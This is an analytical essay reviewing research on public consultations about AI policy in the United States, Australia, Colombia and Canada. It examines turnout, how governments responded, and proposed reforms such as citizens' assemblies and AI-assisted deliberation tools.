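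The comparison shows where the comments and the plan overlap, but not whether the comments influenced the plan. The administration had promoted data centres and energy production before it released the plan, so companies that wanted the same things would have found a match whether or not anyone read their submissions. The plan's omissions are more informative. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented had raised copyright, and the plan does not mention it. Trump gave a reason for rejecting the artists' view in his speech announcing the plan, rather than in the plan itself. He argued that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it holds back innovation.

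## Australia and Colombia compared, and the reforms Aaronson proposes

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno compare the NTIA consultation with one in Australia and one in Colombia. They chose these countries partly because all three published the comments they received, which some governments do not do. The sample therefore leans towards open governments, so a poor result here would be a bad sign for less open ones. Australia did not fully meet the publication criterion, as it published only 447 of its 510 submissions because the rest were confidential.

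### Two months in Australia, nine days in Colombia

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources ran its consultation on responsible AI from 1 June to 4 August 2023. On the first day, it published a discussion paper, background documents and links to earlier consultations. Officials also held three roundtables with ministers (64 attendees), an online town hall (345) and eight other roundtables (140). They did not release the attendees' names, so the researchers could not tell whether these events reached anyone new. The written material assumed that readers already knew something about AI governance.

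While the consultation was open, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a government programme that had unlawfully used automated tools to reclaim welfare payments, often from vulnerable people. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal made Australians more willing to comment on AI. That would fit Olson's argument, but the only evidence is the timing.

Colombia's science ministry, MinCiencias, announced in August 2023 that it would write a roadmap for the ethical and sustainable adoption of AI. It released a draft on 27 January 2024, took comments through a Google form from 29 January to 6 February, and published the final version on 12 February. The call for comments on its website did not include the draft, and one respondent mentioned trouble finding it. The ministry posted about the call on social media on 1 February, five days before the deadline.

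The ministry answered the researchers' questions in a May 2025 email, saying that its technical team had "carefully analyzed" the comments and incorporated relevant contributions into the final document. It said it had wanted the public to check and improve the roadmap's innovation paths, strategic problems, objectives and priorities. It also said it had advertised the call on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and its website, and had invited various state bodies to take part.

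According to Aaronson and Moreno, the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content, and the ministry did not identify any changes that came from the consultation. This makes the ministry's claim doubtful, but the ministry could have made small changes without marking them, and the researchers do not report a line-by-line comparison. Colombia had done better a few years earlier, when the president's office published a reply to each comment on its ethical framework for AI.

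Individuals sent 36 percent of Australia's published submissions, firms 24 percent, and research organisations and non-profits about 15 percent each. In Colombia, 58 percent of respondents came from academia and 25 percent from the private sector, and only one of the 73 counted as an individual. These figures are hard to compare because Colombia's form asked people which sector they worked in. A professor who answered it as a private citizen would probably have counted as academia, but would have counted as an individual when writing to NTIA without naming a university.

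The October 2025 preprint also gives inconsistent figures for Australia. It lists 47 anonymous individuals in a table but 81, the American figure, in the text. Trade associations account for 6.7 percent of submissions in the table and 14.3 percent in the text. The table is safer to rely on because its counts add up to 447.

### How low was the turnout?

Aaronson and Moreno stress that less than one percent of each population commented. This is true but not very informative, because hardly any consultation reaches one percent. To reach it, Australia would have needed about 266,000 submissions and the United States 3.4 million. In 2020, Statistics Canada ran an open online survey about the effects of COVID-19, which affected everyone. Aaronson reports that 37,000 people took part, which is about 0.1 percent of Canadians.

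A university press notice, George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025), puts turnout in the three countries at "far less than 0.01%". That is closer to the truth, but comments per million people show the differences better:

| Consultation | Responses | Population (millions, rounded) | Responses per million |
|---|---|---|---|
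| United States, open model weights, 2024 | 326 | 340 | 1 |
| Colombia, AI roadmap, 2024 | 73 | 53 | 1.4 |
| Chile, draft AI policy, 2020–21 | 209 | 19.5 | 11 |
| Australia, responsible AI, 2023 | 510 | 26.6 | 19 |
| United States, AI Action Plan, 2025 | 10,068 | 340 | 30 |
| Canada, AI strategy, 2025 | 11,300 | 41.6 | 270 |

NTIA received more than four times as many comments as Colombia, but fewer per person. Australia received about 14 times as many comments per person as Colombia, and Canada about 14 times as many as Australia. The consultations covered different subjects, however, and NTIA's narrow technical questions were never likely to attract as many people as a national strategy.

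A higher participation rate would not have made the commenters representative. Statistics Canada warned that its 37,000 volunteers were not a representative sample. A well-designed poll of 1,000 people would describe national opinion better. If officials mainly want to learn about problems they have missed, one well-informed comment can be more useful than thousands of others.

### Was Australia unresponsive?

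In January 2024 the Australian government published an interim response summarizing the comments it had received and its plans. It set up a temporary expert group to advise on AI safeguards, or "guardrails", and promised to explore a permanent advisory body. Aaronson and Moreno connect its response to suggestions from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual, among others. Yet they conclude that none of the three governments "really took the comments they received and changed policies", and they place all three at "acknowledge" on the adapted spectrum.

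Australia should have passed "respond" under the test that Aaronson and Zable used in 2023, since it explained how public input had influenced a decision. Its evidence is much better than that of Germany, which passed. The verdict that Australia failed holds only under the stricter 2025 definition, and only if creating an advisory group does not count as changing policy. Even according to the university's press notice, Australia made "limited adjustments".

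Later events reflect less well on Australia. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes as focused on testing, transparency and accountability. The temporary expert group stopped work at the end of that month. In its National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025, the government confirmed that it would not make the guardrails mandatory. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called this "a major reversal".

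The law firm MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* explains that the government chose to rely on existing laws instead, including those on privacy and consumer protection. The government also dropped the permanent advisory body, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Australia’s official plan for AI safety isn’t much more than a single dot point*. It still planned an AI Safety Institute, which was recruiting staff when that article appeared. Australia therefore entered 2026 without the mandatory safeguards or the permanent body proposed as a result of its 2023 consultation.

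This seems to vindicate Aaronson and Moreno, but the government may have reversed course in response to comments. The privacy association IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reports that, according to the government's web page for the guardrails proposal, feedback on the proposal helped to shape the new plan. If businesses persuaded the government to drop the guardrails, it passed the 2025 test, because it took comments and changed policy. That test does not distinguish listening to the public from listening to the companies the government had planned to regulate.

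### Reaching people and preparing them

Aaronson and her co-authors end each of the three papers with proposals. The longest list is in *Lost in Translation*, which CIGI published as *Public Concerns About AI Are Getting Lost in Translation*. She and Moreno announce eight reforms, but the preprint numbers only seven. George Washington University's accompanying data page, *Spreadsheets for Public Concerns about AI are Getting Lost in Translation*, lists all eight. The missing reform is for governments to do more to ensure that citizens have an opportunity to comment, which overlaps with several of the others.

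Several proposals are meant to help more people find out about a consultation. Aaronson and Zable repeat the OECD's advice to advertise and to work with civil society groups and schools. They also suggest paying people, as some pollsters do, and criticise short comment periods. Aaronson and Moreno add regular online town halls and publicity from trusted people such as celebrities, academics and business leaders. Of their three cases, only Australia tried much of this, and it received the most submissions. But it also gave people the most time to comment, and Robodebt was in the news, so it is unclear how much the outreach contributed.

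If Olson is right, paying participants should raise turnout more than publicity does, but on an open website it would also attract people who only want the money. Officials can more easily pay a small group they have invited.

Open websites already receive fake comments. In 2021, New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to the US Federal Communications Commission in 2017 about internet regulation were fake. Language models make such campaigns cheaper and harder to detect. Removing duplicates would not catch the fakes, because a model can word every comment differently. An agency could require proof of identity, but that would discourage people who want to stay anonymous. The eight reforms include no defence against fake comments, and some would make an open website easier to flood.

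Aaronson and Zable want governments to help people comment usefully by teaching AI literacy and publishing plain-language guides and videos in one accessible place. These would explain how AI affects daily life. They also note that governments seldom translate material into Indigenous or foreign languages.

Aaronson describes one project that prepared people thoroughly, although a company ran it. In December 2022, Meta and Stanford University brought together nearly 6,000 social media users from 32 countries for a weekend of discussion about bullying and harassment. The participants received written and video briefings on 56 proposals, with arguments for and against, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. A similar group that did not take part filled in the same questionnaires, so the organisers could measure what the discussion had changed. A ministry could at least copy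 the briefings, since a guide that presents both sides is less likely to steer people towards the government's view.

Aaronson and Moreno also suggest that free chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini could help people understand technical documents. This suggestion is in some tension with their warning about advisers who have an interest in how governments regulate AI, because the companies that make these chatbots have the same interest.

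Canada's 2026 strategy promises free AI training, which is close to Aaronson's literacy reform, but the government's purpose is different. According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Think Twice*, the strategy acknowledges public scepticism and concludes that "Canadians need to trust in its promise". Aaronson wants people to understand AI so that they can take part in decisions about it, and some may become more sceptical as they learn.

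### Hearing from a cross-section of the public

Better publicity can still leave out people without internet access, so Aaronson and Zable endorse proposals by Derechos Digitales for in-person meetings with people in remote places and people with disabilities. Volunteers will also still differ from people who do not take part. To address this, Aaronson looks to citizens' assemblies, in which organisers invite a random sample of the public to hear evidence and discuss it. She writes that France, the European Union and Taiwan have held assemblies on AI.

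The US government has not organised an assembly on AI, but Baobao Zhang, a professor at Syracuse University, organised one in 2023. Forty people from across the country met online, heard from experts, and discussed the use of AI with administrative records, health records, browsing histories and facial recognition. Zhang paid them with money from foundations. Aaronson reports that people who attend such assemblies generally come to understand AI and feel heard. One of her two sources is the event report on this assembly, which is weaker evidence than an outside evaluation. No agency had asked for the participants' advice, so the event could not show whether officials would have used it.

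An assembly this small also leaves some people unrepresented. A group that makes up four percent of the population would have one or two members among 40, who would be unlikely to reflect the range of views within it. Aaronson acknowledges that representation is difficult. She cites a review of ten attempts to involve the public in data governance, most of which failed to get a representative sample, and a 2024 paper that found no agreement on whom to include. Foreign residents, for instance, live under a country's AI policy but are not citizens.

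Cost is another obstacle. Aaronson concedes that a real exchange between the public and officials is "often expensive", whereas a call for comments is cheap. She does not say what her alternatives would cost. A government that cannot afford an assembly for every policy would have to choose which policies get one, and could leave out the most contentious.

In Canada, research institutes have tried combining the two methods. Gen(Z)AI, a partnership that includes the AI institute Mila, held a youth forum on AI and posted the forum's recommendations online in December 2025. A small group did the detailed work, and anyone in Canada could then respond to it. Like Zhang's assembly, Gen(Z)AI was not a government project.

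### Citizen science and AI-assisted discussion

In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson proposes that governments also use citizen science, in which members of the public help carry out research. An agency might, for example, ask volunteers to question several chatbots about welfare benefits and record the errors. Aaronson thinks this makes people feel valued, but warns that the data may be inaccurate or unrepresentative and that many people would find it too much work. It is also better suited to studying how AI systems behave than to deciding what the government should allow.

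She writes that Taiwan and New Zealand have used this approach, but the projects she cites, vTaiwan and Scoop Hivemind, were online discussions in which people voted on one another's statements. They better support another of her ideas, using software to find points of agreement in a large group. She tried such software at a conference she organised in December 2023, where participants used a tool from the firm Consensus AI to discuss how to govern the data behind generative AI. They found little consensus but agreed on several practical steps.

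Aaronson and Moreno cite an experiment with a discussion tool called Thinkscape as evidence that AI can help people feel heard. For *Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI*, Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues recruited two groups of about 75 people each. The tool split each group into about 15 teams of five and gave each team an AI agent. Every 30 to 60 seconds, the agents passed ideas between teams, so an argument could spread through the whole group while each person talked with only a few others.

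Each group spent 12 minutes using Thinkscape and 12 minutes in an ordinary chat room with all 75 people, with the order reversed for the second group. They had to think of new uses for traffic cones in one session and toilet plungers in the other. In 147 survey responses, 75 percent preferred Thinkscape overall, and more than 80 percent said it made them feel more heard.

Aaronson and Moreno attribute the study to "Carnegie Mellon researchers", but only three of its six authors work there. The other three, including the lead author, work for Unanimous AI, which describes Thinkscape as its own platform in *Thinkscape enables Real-time Group Brainstorming at Unprecedented Scale*. The press release that Aaronson and Moreno cite, Carnegie Mellon University's *Using Principles of Swarm Intelligence, Tepper Study Compared Platforms That Allow Brainstorming*, names the company as a partner. Aaronson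 and Moreno also write that the process can work with more than 250 people. The experiment did not test this, and in the press release one of the study's authors calls for studies of much larger groups.

The results have little to do with public consultation, though the company's involvement does not make them wrong. A chat room with 75 people typing at once is easy to improve on, and the topic, traffic cones, put nobody's job or welfare payments at risk. The participants felt heard by one another, but Aaronson complains that officials do not listen. If a ministry used such a tool and then ignored the results, people would feel heard without having any influence.

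### Getting governments to answer

The remaining reforms concern what officials do after receiving comments. Aaronson and Moreno want governments to monitor their comment websites consistently, name a contact who is always available, and show how they responded. They also recommend using language models to summarise large numbers of comments, although summarising comments does not replace responding to them. Canada's innovation department used language models this way in 2025, for what it called the largest consultation in its history. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, criticised the department for what it left out of its account of the results.

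Newer forms of participation don't guarantee that governments will respond either. France invited public comment before the AI summit it held in Paris in February 2025 and promised to use the results to shape the agenda. Aaronson found no evidence that it had. None of the eight reforms would require a government to act on public input, or even to explain why it refused. Requiring governments to publish their reasons, as US agencies must when they make binding rules, would address her main finding more directly than a town hall would, and would still leave the decision with elected officials.

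One private experiment shows what a fuller response to public input could look like. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, worked with the AI company Anthropic to have a representative group of Americans draft principles for Anthropic's model, Claude. They then compared a model trained on these principles with one trained on principles written by Anthropic's researchers. According to an account by the project's founders, which Aaronson cites, the model trained on the public's principles was less biased and just as capable. The participants' work had a measurable effect, which most commenters in Aaronson's studies could not claim.

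A deeper objection is that Aaronson expects the wrong thing of the public. She and Moreno begin *Lost in Translation* with the idea that democratic government is a dialogue, and cite the philosopher John Dewey's 1927 book *The Public and Its Problems*. Dewey was partly answering the journalist Walter Lippmann, who had argued two years earlier in *The Phantom Public* that citizens cannot study every question their government faces. Lippmann thought the public could only step in when something had gone wrong, and back whoever seemed most likely to fix it. The people who wrote to the White House in 2025 about copyright, but not the rest of AI policy, behaved much as Lippmann would have expected.

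If Lippmann was right, a government could spend heavily on AI literacy and town halls and still hear mostly from people with something at stake. But waiting until the public has a reason to intervene is dangerous. By the time the royal commission reported on Robodebt, the programme had already harmed the people it wrongly pursued.
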